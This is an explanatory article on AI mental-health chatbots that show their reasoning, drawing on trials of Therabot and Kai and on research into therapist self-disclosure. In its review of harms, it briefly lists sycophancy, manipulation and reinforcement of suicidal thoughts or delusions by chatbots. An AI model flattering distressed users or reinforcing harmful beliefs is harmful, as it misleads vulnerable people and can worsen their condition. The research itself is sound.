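# Showing users an AI counselor's reasoning: effects on trust and harm

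## What does an AI counselor show when it shows its reasoning?

An AI counselor is any chatbot that someone uses for emotional or mental-health support. Some are built for this purpose. Therabot, from a laboratory at Dartmouth College, and Kai, an Israeli platform, both draw on cognitive behavioral therapy, which works on habits of thought and action. Others are general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude. Their makers did not create them to deliver mental health care, as the American Psychological Association (2025) noted in a health advisory, but people frequently use them for it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) collected surveys in which between 24% and 48.7% of users of large language models (the systems behind these chatbots) turned to them for mental health.

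Many chatbots now show text presented as their thinking, either before or beside the reply. *Visible reasoning* is any text that the user sees as the system's thinking or its reasons. A person who has just confessed to something shameful may read both the advice and an account of how the chatbot arrived at it. The account might help that person judge the advice, but it might also make poor advice more persuasive, upset them or deepen their attachment to the chatbot. Few experiments have directly tested visible reasoning in emotional support, so much of the argument on either side relies on evidence from human therapists who explain themselves and from people who use AI explanations for other kinds of decisions.

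Some evidence suggests that AI counselors help. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau assigned 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to either four weeks with Therabot or a waiting list. Among the 106 people who had the chatbot, depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31% and eating disorder concerns by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Users also reported a therapeutic alliance (the bond between client and therapist, and their agreement on goals and tasks) similar to that in outpatient psychotherapy. But a waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it don't get the attention that comes with any treatment. Staff also monitored the trial, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns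 such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply.

In a newer and larger trial, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks of Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*). On a 21-point anxiety questionnaire, Kai users improved by 2.17 points more than students in group therapy. Much of that gap came from the comparison groups getting worse. In a second paper by the same team with nearly identical results, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), the Kai group's average score fell by about 0.9 points while the other two rose by about 1.2. The students rated their own symptoms, and about 35% of each group had dropped out by the three-month follow-up (Psychiatric News, *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*).

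The pooled results are more modest. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials of generative chatbots, which found a small reduction in depression (a standardized difference of 0.21) and no significant reduction in anxiety. Fourteen of the trials were at high risk of bias. It is also unclear whether purpose-built systems do better than general ones. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that divided 185 adults among a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and a control group. Both chatbots reduced depression scores relative to the control group, with no significant difference between the two. None of the Therabot, Kai and ChatGPT comparisons tested a chatbot with visible reasoning against the same chatbot without it.

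### How a model writes a trace

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and adds it to the text. A *reasoning model* works the same way but is trained to write out working steps before it answers.

When a message arrives, the software gives the model the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation and the new message. The model first writes out its working step by step. It may restate the problem, try an approach, drop it and try another. This text is the *reasoning trace*. A marker ends the trace, and the model then writes the reply, predicting each token from both the trace and the conversation. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, says its models produce reasoning steps before the final answer. Once the reply is written, the software determines how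 much of all this the user sees.

The model can write a reasoning trace without showing it to the user, and hiding the trace doesn't change the reply. Because the reply builds on the trace, a reader can learn something from the trace about how the model produced the reply. How much is uncertain, since influences missing from the trace may also shape the reply.

### Four forms of visible reasoning

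Suppose a user writes, "I snapped at my partner last night and I feel worthless." Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) gave participants a similar sample problem in *Watching AI Think*, an experiment on chatbots. The chatbot replies that one sharp exchange doesn't determine a person's worth, asks what happened just before it, and suggests a short apology for the exact words the user regrets. The table gives invented wording for four displays that could accompany this reply.

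| Form | What the user might read |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | "User snapped at partner, says 'worthless.' Guilt over one act has become a verdict on the whole self. Could be low mood. No mention of self-harm, so a crisis message would be too much, but keep an eye on it. Apology plan? They might overdo it and grovel. Ask what came before. I only have one side of this argument. Keep the apology short and specific." |
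| Reasoning summary | "Thinking about guilt after an argument. Considering whether to suggest an apology or first ask what led up to it." |
| Stated rationale | "I'm asking what happened just before because that often shows what you could do differently next time." |
| Displayed intention | "I want to be supportive and non-judgmental, and to help this person feel less alone." |

The trace is the rawest of these. It includes options the model dropped and judgments about the user that the reply leaves out. In the example, only the trace shows that the system considered the risk of self-harm.

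A *reasoning summary* is a version of the trace that has been shortened or rewritten for the user. OpenAI said in February 2025 that the model reviews the raw text, removes unsafe content and simplifies complex ideas (quoted in Mezha.Media, *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail*, 2025). Such a procedure could easily drop the line about self-harm, and the user would have no way of knowing.

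A *stated rationale* is the part of a chatbot's reply that explains why it asks a question or suggests a step, much as a therapist might explain the point of an exercise. It doesn't require a reasoning model, since even a simple scripted program can print one. Users can also examine the rationale for themselves. Someone who reads that the moments before a quarrel are informative can think back to a recent quarrel and decide whether that is true.

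A *displayed intention* is a short statement of the system's aims or feelings, shown as its thinking. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, a pane above the chatbot's answer showed text such as "I aim to provide the user with a safe and supportive environment" for five seconds. The researchers generated the advice with the same instructions in every condition, so only the displayed thinking differed by design. They also mention an earlier mental-health chatbot that displayed reflections like "That makes me sad." A user can believe or doubt such a statement, but cannot use it to check whether a short apology is a good idea.

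Cox and colleagues observe that commercial chatbots increasingly present statements of values and goals as "thinking", where one might expect inference. Two apps may both advertise that they show their thinking when one displays a reasoning trace and the other a line of reassurance, so the results of an experiment on one form may not apply to another.

*Identity disclosure* is separate from showing reasoning, and a chatbot can do either without the other. Users learn from a notice such as "You are talking to an AI, not a licensed therapist" what kind of thing is replying, but not why it gave a particular reply.

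### What the main chatbots display

Visible traces became familiar in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 for free. R1 showed its trace, also called a chain of thought, before its answer. Platformer's *DeepSeek is also a design story* compared this to having an assistant who first lays out what you seem to want and how they plan to do it, and called the decision to show it a "surprise hit."

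The largest American developers have mostly chosen to show less than the full reasoning trace. In February 2025, OpenAI began giving users of its o3-mini model more detailed summaries but still declined to show the full trace. *The summary isn't the thinking*, a 2026 blog post by a developer named Max, describes the same arrangement, in which OpenAI's servers send a summary and keep the original.

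Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned the full text of its reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason, in *Extended thinking*, was to keep the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse." According to the company's 2026 documentation, what a developer sees is "never the raw chain of thought," and a setting controls whether even the summary is returned. For one model, Claude Mythos Preview, the reasoning is omitted by default and summaries are available on request, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*.

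The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen return the reasoning trace word for word, according to the software engineer Goedecke, who was writing when GPT-5 was current. The evidence for Google's models is poor. *Hidden chain of thought*, an anonymous set of developer notes, reports that Gemini 3 Pro returns a summary of about 200 characters, but the same notes are wrong about what Claude returns.

Much of this documentation covers the programming interfaces that other companies use to build their own apps. Anyone who builds a counseling app on Claude can show users the summary, hide it, or replace it with a line stating the AI's intention. So in late 2026, a person who asks Claude or ChatGPT about a quarrel will probably see a summary or nothing, while a person who asks DeepSeek may see the whole trace. In smaller apps, the designer decides what users see.

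### Trust, reliance and dependence

*Trust* is a user's belief that the chatbot is competent and means well. *Reliance* is acting on its advice. Either can occur without the other. For example, someone with nobody else to ask at two in the morning may follow advice they half doubt. *Over-reliance* is acting on the advice when it is wrong.

Researchers often measure whether showing a chatbot's reasoning raises trust. But suppose the chatbot had agreed with the user who snapped at their partner that the partner provoked it, and had advised the user to wait for an apology. The line "I want to be supportive and non-judgmental" would fit above that reply as well as it fit above the original. If the line raises trust in both replies equally, it makes the bad one more dangerous, because the user is more likely to follow it.

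Some invented numbers show what is at stake. A chatbot gives good advice in 80 of every 100 conversations, and users follow 60% of its advice whether it is good or bad. They act on 48 good suggestions and 12 bad ones. Now a reassuring display lifts the rate to 80% across the board, and they act on 64 good suggestions and 16 bad ones. Sixteen more good outcomes against four more bad ones is a gain only if following bad advice costs less than four times what following good advice brings. In general, let *p* be the share of advice that is good, *b* the benefit of following good advice and *h* the harm of following bad advice. A display that raises the rate of following by *r*, whatever the quality of the advice, changes the average outcome by

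*r* × (*pb* − (1 − *p*)*h*).

The result is negative if the harm is large enough, and in mental health a single bad suggestion can do a lot of harm.

*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with the quality of the advice. Suppose a counselor gave 80 good suggestions and 20 bad ones. If a display led users to follow 80% of the good advice and only 30% of the bad, they would act on 64 good suggestions and 6 bad ones, and would be better off whatever the stakes. We can't tell from average scores for trust, satisfaction or alliance whether users' trust is calibrated. In a trial of Therabot, users rated their alliance with it about as highly as clients rate theirs with human therapists, but staff had to correct 13 replies. The ratings don't show whether the people who received those replies noticed anything wrong.

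*Dependence* is use of the chatbot that is hard to cut back and that displaces other people, care or the user's own judgment. It builds up over many conversations. Someone who consults the chatbot after every quarrel before speaking to their partner may be dependent even if the advice is good each time and so over-reliance never arises.

### How large are the harms?

Nobody has good estimates of *p* or *h* for AI counselors. The broadest survey of what might go wrong is the one by Diel and colleagues, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in August 2026. The reviewers started from 3,137 articles and kept 119. Of these, 32 are conceptual papers, which argue about harms without measuring them, and from those papers the reviewers drew 22 types of harm in five groups:

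- psychiatric harm, such as reinforcement of suicidal thoughts or delusions, emotional dependence, manipulation, and damage to a patient's relationship with an existing therapist
- relational harm, including social withdrawal and, in children, missed practice at dealing with other people
- cognitive harm, chiefly weaker critical thinking in people who hand their mental work to the chatbot
- failures in the output: invented facts, bias, dangerous content, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong
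- problems of governance and privacy, from leaks of health data to the sudden shutdown of a service that someone leans on

Privacy comes up most often, in 13 of the conceptual papers, followed by invented facts and bias with 12 each. These counts measure how much scholars worry about each harm, not how often it occurs. Diel and colleagues call the conceptual work speculative because it remains unclear how often the harms occur and how badly they affect people.

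The review includes 29 studies that gathered data on the use of chatbots for mental health support, but 18 of them tested chatbots on simulated queries or benchmarks. Those tests show that chatbots can mishandle a crisis or misjudge how severe a case is, but not what a real user would do after reading the reply. Only two of the 29 studies looked at actual conversations between patients and chatbots. One survey suggested that regular users seldom encounter harmful content. Much of the serious harm on record, including cases that involve suicide or delusions, comes from people using general-purpose chatbots with no clinician involved, whereas the Therabot trial was supervised.

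Visible reasoning is not one of the 22 types. The closest type is therapeutic misconception, described in two of the conceptual papers, in which simulated empathy and validation lead users to overestimate how much the chatbot can help and underestimate its limits. Those papers discuss how chatbots behave and how companies describe them, in words like "compassionate." A reasoning pane in which the chatbot professes its own compassion seems likely to have a similar effect, though this is an inference that no study in the review tested.

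## What happens when human therapists disclose things about themselves or explain their reasoning?

Human therapists have argued for generations over how much to reveal to their clients, and researchers have tested some of their claims in real therapy. A therapist can disclose something personal, such as "I had an anxiety disorder too", or share clinical reasoning, such as "I think you avoid parties because you expect people to laugh at you, so let's test that". A chatbot's displayed intention, such as "I want to be supportive", resembles personal disclosure. Its traces, summaries and stated rationales are closer to shared reasoning, but experiments on therapists have mostly tested personal disclosure.

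### What therapists reveal about themselves

*Therapist Self-Disclosure and Immediacy* (Hill, Knox and Pinto-Coelho, 2018) separates two things that older studies often treated as one. It defines *self-disclosure* narrowly, as a spoken revelation about the therapist's life outside therapy. *Immediacy* is talk about what is happening between therapist and client right now, such as "I'm feeling annoyed that you are frequently late for sessions."

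In one example, a woman who doubted that her therapist could understand her struggle with drugs asked whether he had ever tried any. He said he had. The answer shocked her, but it made him seem "a kindred spirit" and brought her closer to him. In another, a 27-year-old therapist responded to a 52-year-old client's long story by gently pressing him about his feelings, and he bristled. She asked whether such questions were all right. He eventually admitted that he hated being interrupted in the middle of a story, and the two agreed to keep checking how they were getting along.

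Psychoanalysts traditionally believed they should act as blank screens so that clients could project their own feelings onto them. Humanistic therapists thought a therapist's openness helped clients get better. Some psychoanalysts have since come to accept self-disclosure. *Reexamination of Therapist Self-Disclosure* cites Renik, who dismissed the "pretense of anonymity" and argued that since analysts disclose things anyway, they should ask what principles guide their disclosures.

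Therapists rarely disclose things about themselves. According to Hill and colleagues, an earlier review found that self-disclosure and immediacy together made up 0% to 4% of therapists' responses. Immediacy alone reached 12% to 38% in three successful cases, but those therapists specialized in working on relationships.

### Ratings of imagined therapists

*The impact of counselor self-disclosure on clients* (Henretty, Currier and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis of the largest body of experiments, 53 studies that compared counselors who disclosed something with counselors who didn't. Overall, participants viewed the disclosing counselors more favorably and expected to be more likely to open up to them. Disclosures that revealed a similarity between counselor and client were also received favorably, and made people more willing to come back.

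Hill and colleagues point out that 94% of these studies were simulations, in which people who are not clients typically read a transcript or watch a video and then rate the therapist. Results also varied with the type of session, the control group and the researchers' bias for or against disclosure. The link between researchers' bias and results is a reason for caution about the favorable average.

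A newer pair of simulations, reported in *Leading by example* (Robertson, Cruwys and colleagues, 2025), found much smaller effects. In total, 545 people read a short scenario about a first session of group therapy for depression. In the first experiment, 141 recent therapy clients and 141 mental health care providers each read one of four versions, in which the therapist disclosed nothing or mentioned years of professional experience with depression, a past depression or a current one. Participants in all four groups gave similar ratings of how likable and expert the therapist was and how well therapy would go. On a five-point scale of positive perceptions, the therapist who disclosed nothing averaged 3.90 and the one who mentioned a past depression averaged 3.97.

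Participants rated the recovered therapist higher in only one respect, as an example of what the group wanted to become, at 5.37 out of 7 against 4.44 for the therapist who disclosed nothing. The second experiment repeated this result with 263 clients and members of the public, and showed that the disclosure had to fit the group. A therapist who had recovered from anxiety scored 4.99 on the same scale, compared with 5.60 for one who had recovered from depression.

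Robertson and colleagues suggest that earlier positive results may have come from scenarios about individual therapy or from American samples. Their own null results are also limited, because participants who read a few sentences about an imaginary group have little at stake. The experiments do show that clients, therapists and the general public judge such disclosures similarly.

### Disclosure in real therapy

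Experiments with real clients are rare because they require therapists to change what they say during treatment. Barrett and Berman (2001) ran one, published as *Is psychotherapy more effective when therapists disclose information about themselves?* They asked 18 therapists at a university counseling center, all doctoral students, to disclose more than usual to one client and to refrain from disclosing to another. Among the 36 clients, those who heard more disclosures reported less distress from their symptoms and liked their therapist more. Hill and colleagues give differences of 0.91 standard deviations for symptoms and 0.94 for liking. Both are large, but with so few clients the true effects could be much smaller.

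In a later randomized trial in Israel, 86 people with mild to moderate distress received 12 sessions of therapy. Some therapists voiced their feelings about the client or the therapy (immediacy), some disclosed personal facts and some did neither. Of the two kinds of disclosure, immediacy strengthened the treatment's effect on symptoms. This result fits poorly with the simulations that Henretty and colleagues pooled, where disclosures about life outside therapy did especially well. In their survey of the field, *Therapeutic Self-Disclosure within DBT, Schema Therapy, and CBASP*, Köhler, Guhn and colleagues (2017) found only these two randomized trials of disclosure.

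Hill and colleagues collected 21 studies of real therapy, covering 184 cases, and excluded simulations. They counted what happened after a disclosure. Most of the studies relied on interviews or on judges who coded recorded sessions. The table gives the share of cases in which each result followed.

| What followed | Personal self-disclosure (5 studies, 99 cases) | Immediacy (15 studies, 78 cases) |
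|---|---|---|
| Better relationship with the therapist | 64% | 40% |
| New insight | 46% | 24% |
| Better mental health functioning | 45% | 28% |
| Client opened up | 27% | 40% |
| Negative feelings or reactions | 30% | 4% |
| Unhelpful overall | 29% | 39% |
| Damaged relationship | 16% | 3% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a client could report several effects, good and bad. In one interview study of nine clients, seven described a helpful disclosure and four described unhelpful ones.

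Two of the most favorable figures depend heavily on a questionable conversion. To include Barrett and Berman's experiment, Hill and colleagues converted its large average effects into counts, recording 35 of its 36 clients as improved and 35 as having a better relationship. But only half of those clients were in the high-disclosure condition, and an average difference doesn't show how many individuals benefited. Without that experiment, the share with better functioning after personal disclosure falls from 45% to 16%, and the share with a better relationship falls from 64% to 44%.

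The rate of harm is also hard to estimate. Hill and colleagues write that negative effects occurred in up to 30% of cases, although their figure for unhelpful immediacy is 39%. That figure may be too high, because some of it comes from a study that deliberately asked therapists about deadlocked treatments, many of which ended when the client walked out. But some harm went unreported. In the 1990s, one research team interviewed 13 clients about helpful and unhelpful disclosures but published only the results for the helpful ones. Hill and colleagues added the missing data, which showed that eight of the nine clients who recalled an unhelpful disclosure had reacted badly to it.

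Almost all of these studies observed therapy without changing it, so they can't show that the disclosure caused what followed. Kadur, Lüdemann and Andreas (2020), in *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, describe a study of six depressed patients in which self-disclosure, immediacy, challenges and interpretations were all associated with worse outcomes. These statements may have done harm, but it is equally possible that therapists turn to them when treatment is going badly.

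Researchers have studied whether clients like their therapists, open up to them and get better. None of the studies described here mixed good advice with bad, so they don't show whether disclosure helps clients match their trust to the quality of the advice.

### When a disclosure helps

The number of disclosures seems to matter less than their content. Levitt, Minami and colleagues (2016), in *How therapist self-disclosure relates to alliance and outcomes*, studied 52 pairs of therapists and clients and found no link between how often therapists disclosed and how clients fared. Clients had fewer symptoms after disclosures that revealed a similarity between therapist and client than after disclosures that revealed neither similarity nor difference, which agrees with the simulations. The effect of tone is less clear. In the 53 pooled experiments, disclosures with negative content had better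 results than not disclosing, but in these real sessions neutral disclosures were associated with better functioning than either positive or negative ones.

Similarity alone is a poor guide to what a therapist should disclose, though. *Therapist self-disclosure* (Jeffery, 2026) reviewed 24 studies with 1,785 participants and found that therapists preferred to mention cultural similarities to their clients and avoided mentioning differences. Yet acknowledging a difference could build trust, especially where the therapist held more power. Saying "I know how you feel" to someone from the same background could also dismiss what was particular about that person's experience.

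Robertson and colleagues describe an experiment in which students preferred a therapist who listed the symptoms of their own past mental illness without describing how it had damaged their life. Hill and colleagues likewise recommend that therapists keep disclosures brief, give few details, and wait until the relationship is strong. But the client who asked about drugs is an example of how a well-timed answer can itself strengthen the relationship.

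The client's state may matter too. *When to disclose and to whom?* (2021) found that immediacy, or frank remarks about the therapy relationship, was associated with slightly better outcomes among clients who had little difficulty managing their emotions, though the link was only marginal. If the link holds, such remarks may help least the clients who have the most difficulty managing their emotions.

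Therapists commonly follow the rule that they should disclose only problems they have resolved. There is less evidence for this rule than its popularity suggests. In an experiment with 417 adults, cited by Robertson and colleagues, participants preferred a therapist whose mental illness lay in the distant past to one who was currently ill. Robertson and colleagues could not reproduce that preference. Their participants rated the currently depressed therapist's expertise at 4.80 out of 7, compared with 5.35 for the therapist who disclosed nothing, but the overall difference among the four versions of the therapist was not significant. Participants who strongly identified as depressed viewed the currently depressed therapist more favorably than other participants did.

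The case for asking whose need a disclosure serves is stronger. In a review, Jeffery warns against disclosures that come from the therapist's own anxiety and never return the focus to the client, which can leave the client comforting the therapist. The same words may be welcome when they answer the client's question or ease the client's shame, so Jeffery gives more weight to the therapist's purpose and attention to the client than to lists of permitted topics. Jeffery was the only reviewer and openly favors disclosure, but most of these points agree with Hill and colleagues' recommendations.

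Therapists of different schools increasingly agree that never disclosing anything may also harm the client and the therapy, according to an article from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy. Clients from marginalized groups sometimes ask personal questions to test whether a therapist is trustworthy. In one study in Jeffery's review, which looked at therapy with people who have delusions and paranoia, participants described disclosure as almost the only thing that could save the therapeutic alliance.

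### Explaining the treatment

A treatment rationale is the therapist's explanation of why a treatment should work. A cognitive therapist might tell a depressed client that withdrawing from friends removes pleasures that would lift their mood, and that planning small outings should reverse this. The client can then agree, object or notice after two weeks that the outings aren't helping. Therapists may also explain at the start of treatment what they do and what the limits are, which they call role induction.

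Clients who accept the explanation tend to do better, but the average relationship is weak. Fennell and Teasdale, in *Cognitive Therapy for Depression* (1987), found that patients who responded well to a booklet on the treatment were among those who improved fastest. Constantino and colleagues (2018) pooled 24 samples with about 1,500 patients and found a correlation of 0.12 between how credible people found a treatment early on and how well they did by the end. That accounts for between 1% and 2% of the differences in outcome. Some of the correlation may arise because people who already feel better find the treatment more credible.

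In *Persuasion and Healing* (1961), the psychiatrist Jerome Frank argued that every psychotherapy gives clients a plausible account of what is wrong and a procedure that follows from it. The account gives them hope and a reason to take part, even if it isn't true. If Frank is right, an explanation can improve clients' mood while misleading them about the cause of their trouble, so their improvement doesn't show that the explanation is accurate.

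Clients can still test a claim such as "Your mood should lift on days when you see friends" by keeping a diary.

### Sharing the formulation

A *case formulation* is a therapist's account of what caused a client's problems and what keeps them going. For a client who hears threatening voices, the therapist might propose that early bullying led the client to believe other people are dangerous, and that this belief now shapes how they interpret the voices. Many cognitive therapists draw the formulation as a diagram and go through it with the client. A formulation resembles an AI's reasoning trace much more closely than a story about the therapist's past does, because it contains judgments about the person reading it.

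*Impact of Case Formulation in Cognitive Behaviour Therapy for Psychosis* (Chadwick, Williams and Mackenzie, 2003) followed 13 people through the sessions in which therapists shared their formulation of the client's problems. Afterwards the therapists thought the relationship had improved, but the clients' own ratings did not change, and sharing the formulation did not measurably reduce their distress. In interviews, many clients said they now understood their problems better, and some felt reassured or more hopeful. Others found it saddening, upsetting or worrying. Seeing their difficulties connected in a single diagram can be a relief to clients, but it can also make those difficulties look older and more entrenched than they had thought.

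The difference between the two sets of ratings matters to anyone who designs explanations, because sharing the formulation would have looked like a success if the researchers had asked only the therapists. The therapists had worked on the formulation and may have felt closer to the client as a result.

Studies of other therapies show a similar gap between what clients say about a formulation and its measured effects. Cognitive analytic therapists write each client a letter explaining how the client's problems developed. In Evans and Parry's (1996) study of four clients who were hard to help, the letter had no clear short-term effect on symptoms or the alliance, although the clients said it affected them strongly. *Efficacy of Narrative Reformulation During Cognitive Analytic Therapy for Depression* (Kellett and colleagues, 2018) is the most direct test, a randomized trial with 95 patients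 that compared the full treatment with the same treatment without the letter. Both groups improved, and the letter added no detectable benefit.

People with depression or anxiety can react more warmly. Redhead, Johnstone and Nightingale (2015) interviewed 10 clients of cognitive behavioral therapy about their formulations, and many said the process made them feel understood and helped them move forward. Such clients had usually worked on the formulation with their therapist and could correct it as they went. The interviews don't show how much of the benefit came from the finished formulation and how much came from building it with someone.

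### Reading the therapist's notes

Patients in several countries can now read what clinicians write about them. The American OpenNotes project began with general medicine. *Inviting Patients to Read Their Doctors' Notes* (Delbanco et al., 2012) reported on 105 primary care doctors who gave more than 13,000 patients online access to their notes. Across the three sites, 77% to 87% of patients who read notes and answered a survey said the notes helped them feel more in control of their care, while 1% to 8% said the notes had caused confusion, worry or offense. The doctors had volunteered for the project, and patients who disliked the notes may have been less likely to return the survey.

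*Words Matter* (Fernández and colleagues, 2021), a larger survey, asked about offense more directly. Of the 22,959 respondents who had read at least one outpatient note, 10.5% had felt judged or offended by something they read. Their complaints included errors, labels and signs that the doctor had not believed them. At a rate of one in ten, a clinic where thousands of patients read their notes would offend hundreds of them.

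Mental health notes contain more personal judgments than a blood pressure record does. In *Embracing the New Age of Transparency*, O'Neill and colleagues (2019) surveyed a small group of patients who had read their therapy notes, and a large majority wanted to keep their access. But a national survey in Sweden by Bärkås and colleagues (2023) found that people with experience of mental health care were more likely than other patients to feel offended by their records and to find errors and omissions in them.

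Whether notes build trust seems to depend on how well they match the conversation. Cromer and colleagues (2017) interviewed 28 American veterans who read their mental health notes online. Trust grew when the notes matched what the clinician had said in person and showed that the clinician had listened. It suffered when patients found a diagnosis or judgment that nobody had mentioned to them, or when a cold note made the clinician's kindness in conversation seem insincere.

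Patients' access to notes also changes what clinicians write. Dobscha and colleagues (2016) surveyed mental health clinicians in the American veterans' health system, and many said they now put less detail into their notes. The notes are gentler for the patient, but they may leave out things another clinician would need to know, and they no longer record the clinician's thinking in quite the same way.

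### What therapists keep to themselves

Even therapists who believe in openness don't share all their reactions. A client's long silences may bore a therapist, or the client may remind the therapist of a domineering father. Psychologists call such reactions *countertransference*. They can reveal something about the client, who may bore or intimidate other people too. But they can also come from the therapist's own past, and then sharing them would burden the client with the therapist's problem.

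Some therapies use these reactions as a technique. Köhler and colleagues describe the Cognitive Behavioral Analysis System of Psychotherapy, a treatment for chronic depression in which a therapist may tell a client who won't look at them, "You make me feel that I don't exist." The therapist is supposed to show how the client's behavior affects others, then help the client see how this response differs from the ones they learned to expect from their parents. The developers call this "disciplined personal involvement."

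Before sharing a reaction with a client, therapists need to know their own sore points well enough to judge where the reaction comes from, and Köhler and colleagues consider regular supervision indispensable. Only then can therapists decide whether sharing it would help the client at that moment. However, Köhler and colleagues found no direct evidence that disclosure contributes to the success of this treatment or the two others they examined.

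American law allows the same kind of filtering. Federal privacy rules give patients a general right to their medical records but exclude psychotherapy notes that a therapist keeps separately. A therapist can use those notes to try out a hunch or record an irritation without telling the client.

### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

The parallel between therapists and chatbots is strongest when they explain the reason for a suggestion. A chatbot can explain why small outings may lift depression in the same words a therapist would use, and the user can test the explanation in the same way. Frank's warning also applies to chatbots. A plausible explanation may encourage people to follow a plan whether or not the explanation describes their problem correctly.

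Formulations and therapy notes are the closest human parallel to a reasoning trace. In the invented example of the user who snapped at their partner, the trace includes the remark that the user "might overdo it and grovel." A therapist might think this and write it in a private note, but would probably tell the client something like "Let's keep the apology short." Research on therapy notes suggests that some users would be offended by the remark, and that others would trust the chatbot less because its reply sounded kinder than its trace. Both are inferences from patients who read notes by human clinicians, so the rate for chatbots could be higher or lower than one in ten.

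The first big difference between a therapist's disclosures and a model's reasoning trace is the therapist's control over what to reveal. *Reexamination of Therapist Self-Disclosure* describes disclosures as inescapable (a visible pregnancy, for instance), inadvertent or deliberate. Nearly all the advice to therapists concerns deliberate disclosure. A model writes its trace without picking out the parts that would help the particular user, and software then displays the text according to a general setting. A summary adds a filter, but a developer designed that filter for all users, without knowing which remark would hurt a particular one.

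Unless they specialize in immediacy, therapists disclose in at most a few percent of their responses, whereas a reasoning pane can appear above every reply. No study of therapists shows how reading a counselor's thoughts 30 times in an evening affects someone.

A chatbot also has no personal experiences to disclose. The evidence is strongest for disclosures that the therapist has faced something similar to the client, and the recovered therapist in the experiments by Robertson and colleagues seemed to show group members that they might recover too. A chatbot that claimed to have recovered from depression would be lying. It could truthfully say that its training data contained many accounts of depression, but the closest human equivalent, a therapist's years of professional experience, did not improve participants' ratings. It is also unclear whether a chatbot has any feeling to report when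 it says something like "That makes me sad". Experiments with chatbots are a better guide to the effects of such statements than research on therapists.

Therapists can see how a client reacts as they speak. Hill and colleagues recommend that therapists observe the client's response to a disclosure, return the focus to the client and then decide whether to disclose again. The young therapist whose client bristled could see that she had raised a sensitive subject and ask about it. A text chatbot receives only what the user types, so it cannot respond if someone reads a hurtful line in the trace and closes the app without typing anything.

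Finally, therapists are accountable for what they say. *To disclose or not to disclose?*, a study of mental health services in England, notes that the professions all have guidance on boundaries, although most of it doesn't mention self-disclosure and none prohibits it. A client who feels wronged by a disclosure can still raise it at the next session or complain to a professional body, and the therapist may already have told a supervisor about it. A company may be held responsible for its chatbot, but usually no professional has read the conversation or knows that the user was upset.

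## Do people trust a supportive chatbot more when it reveals its thinking?

In two short experiments, people who saw a supportive chatbot's thinking felt better understood than people who saw only its replies. The evidence that they also trusted it more is weaker. Both experiments displayed the chatbot's intentions or feelings rather than a full reasoning trace. The main evidence on full traces is what people who used DeepSeek for comfort told journalists or wrote on social media.

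### An aim shown before the advice

In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, 234 people in the United States each described two personal problems to a chatbot. One was a habit they wanted to change, such as skipping workouts, and the other was a recent situation that had left them with a difficult feeling. They sent one message about each problem and received one suggestion for each. The study took each person about ten minutes.

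Seventy-seven participants saw emotionally supportive thinking before the chatbot's suggestion, 80 saw thinking that stressed expertise, and 77 saw none. One person in the expert group felt guilty about spending too little time with their parents. In the thinking pane, the chatbot described its guidance as based on "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies." It then suggested setting aside time each week for a call or a visit.

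The language model GPT-4o wrote both the thinking and the suggestion. For the thinking, the researchers told it to describe the chatbot's values and intentions but not the exact reply. The instructions for the suggestion were the same for every group, so the design did not make the expert group's advice more expert than the advice shown without thinking.

After each suggestion, participants rated their agreement with the ten statements of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS) on sliders from 0 to 100. Six statements, such as "The chatbot sympathized with me", measure emotional responsiveness, and the other four measure understanding and trust. Participants answered further questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives averages across both problems.

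| Rating | Emotional thinking | Expert thinking | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Overall perceived empathy (0–100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |
| Respect (1–7) | 5.51 | 5.49 | 5.26 |
| Desire to continue (1–7) | 4.36 | 4.24 | 3.79 |

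Compared with showing no thinking, showing emotional thinking significantly raised emotional responsiveness, overall empathy and warmth, while showing expert thinking significantly raised only understanding and trust. The three groups did not differ significantly on competence, respect or the desire to talk to the chatbot again.

The 14-point gap in emotional responsiveness is about half a standard deviation. A random person from the group shown emotional thinking would give a higher rating than a random person from the group shown no thinking about 64 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. For expert thinking, the figure on the understanding-and-trust score is about 60.

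The p-value Cox and colleagues give for overall empathy, 0.0033, is wrong. Their test statistic (F = 3.48) corresponds to about 0.03. The printed value is identical to the one for emotional responsiveness, so someone probably copied it by mistake. The corrected value is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but much closer to it.

Participants found the chatbot more emotionally responsive when they discussed feelings than when they discussed habits, whichever display they saw. The effect of the thinking did not significantly depend on the type of problem.

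### How participants read the display

In their written comments, many participants treated the thinking as a sign of effort. One in the emotional group thought the chatbot was "deliberating my circumstances". Another in the expert group said it "was really processing before responding which gave me confidence." But the thinking pane stayed up for five seconds whatever the problem was. A participant who saw no thinking complained that the AI had made minimal effort, but admitted there probably wasn't much more advice to give.

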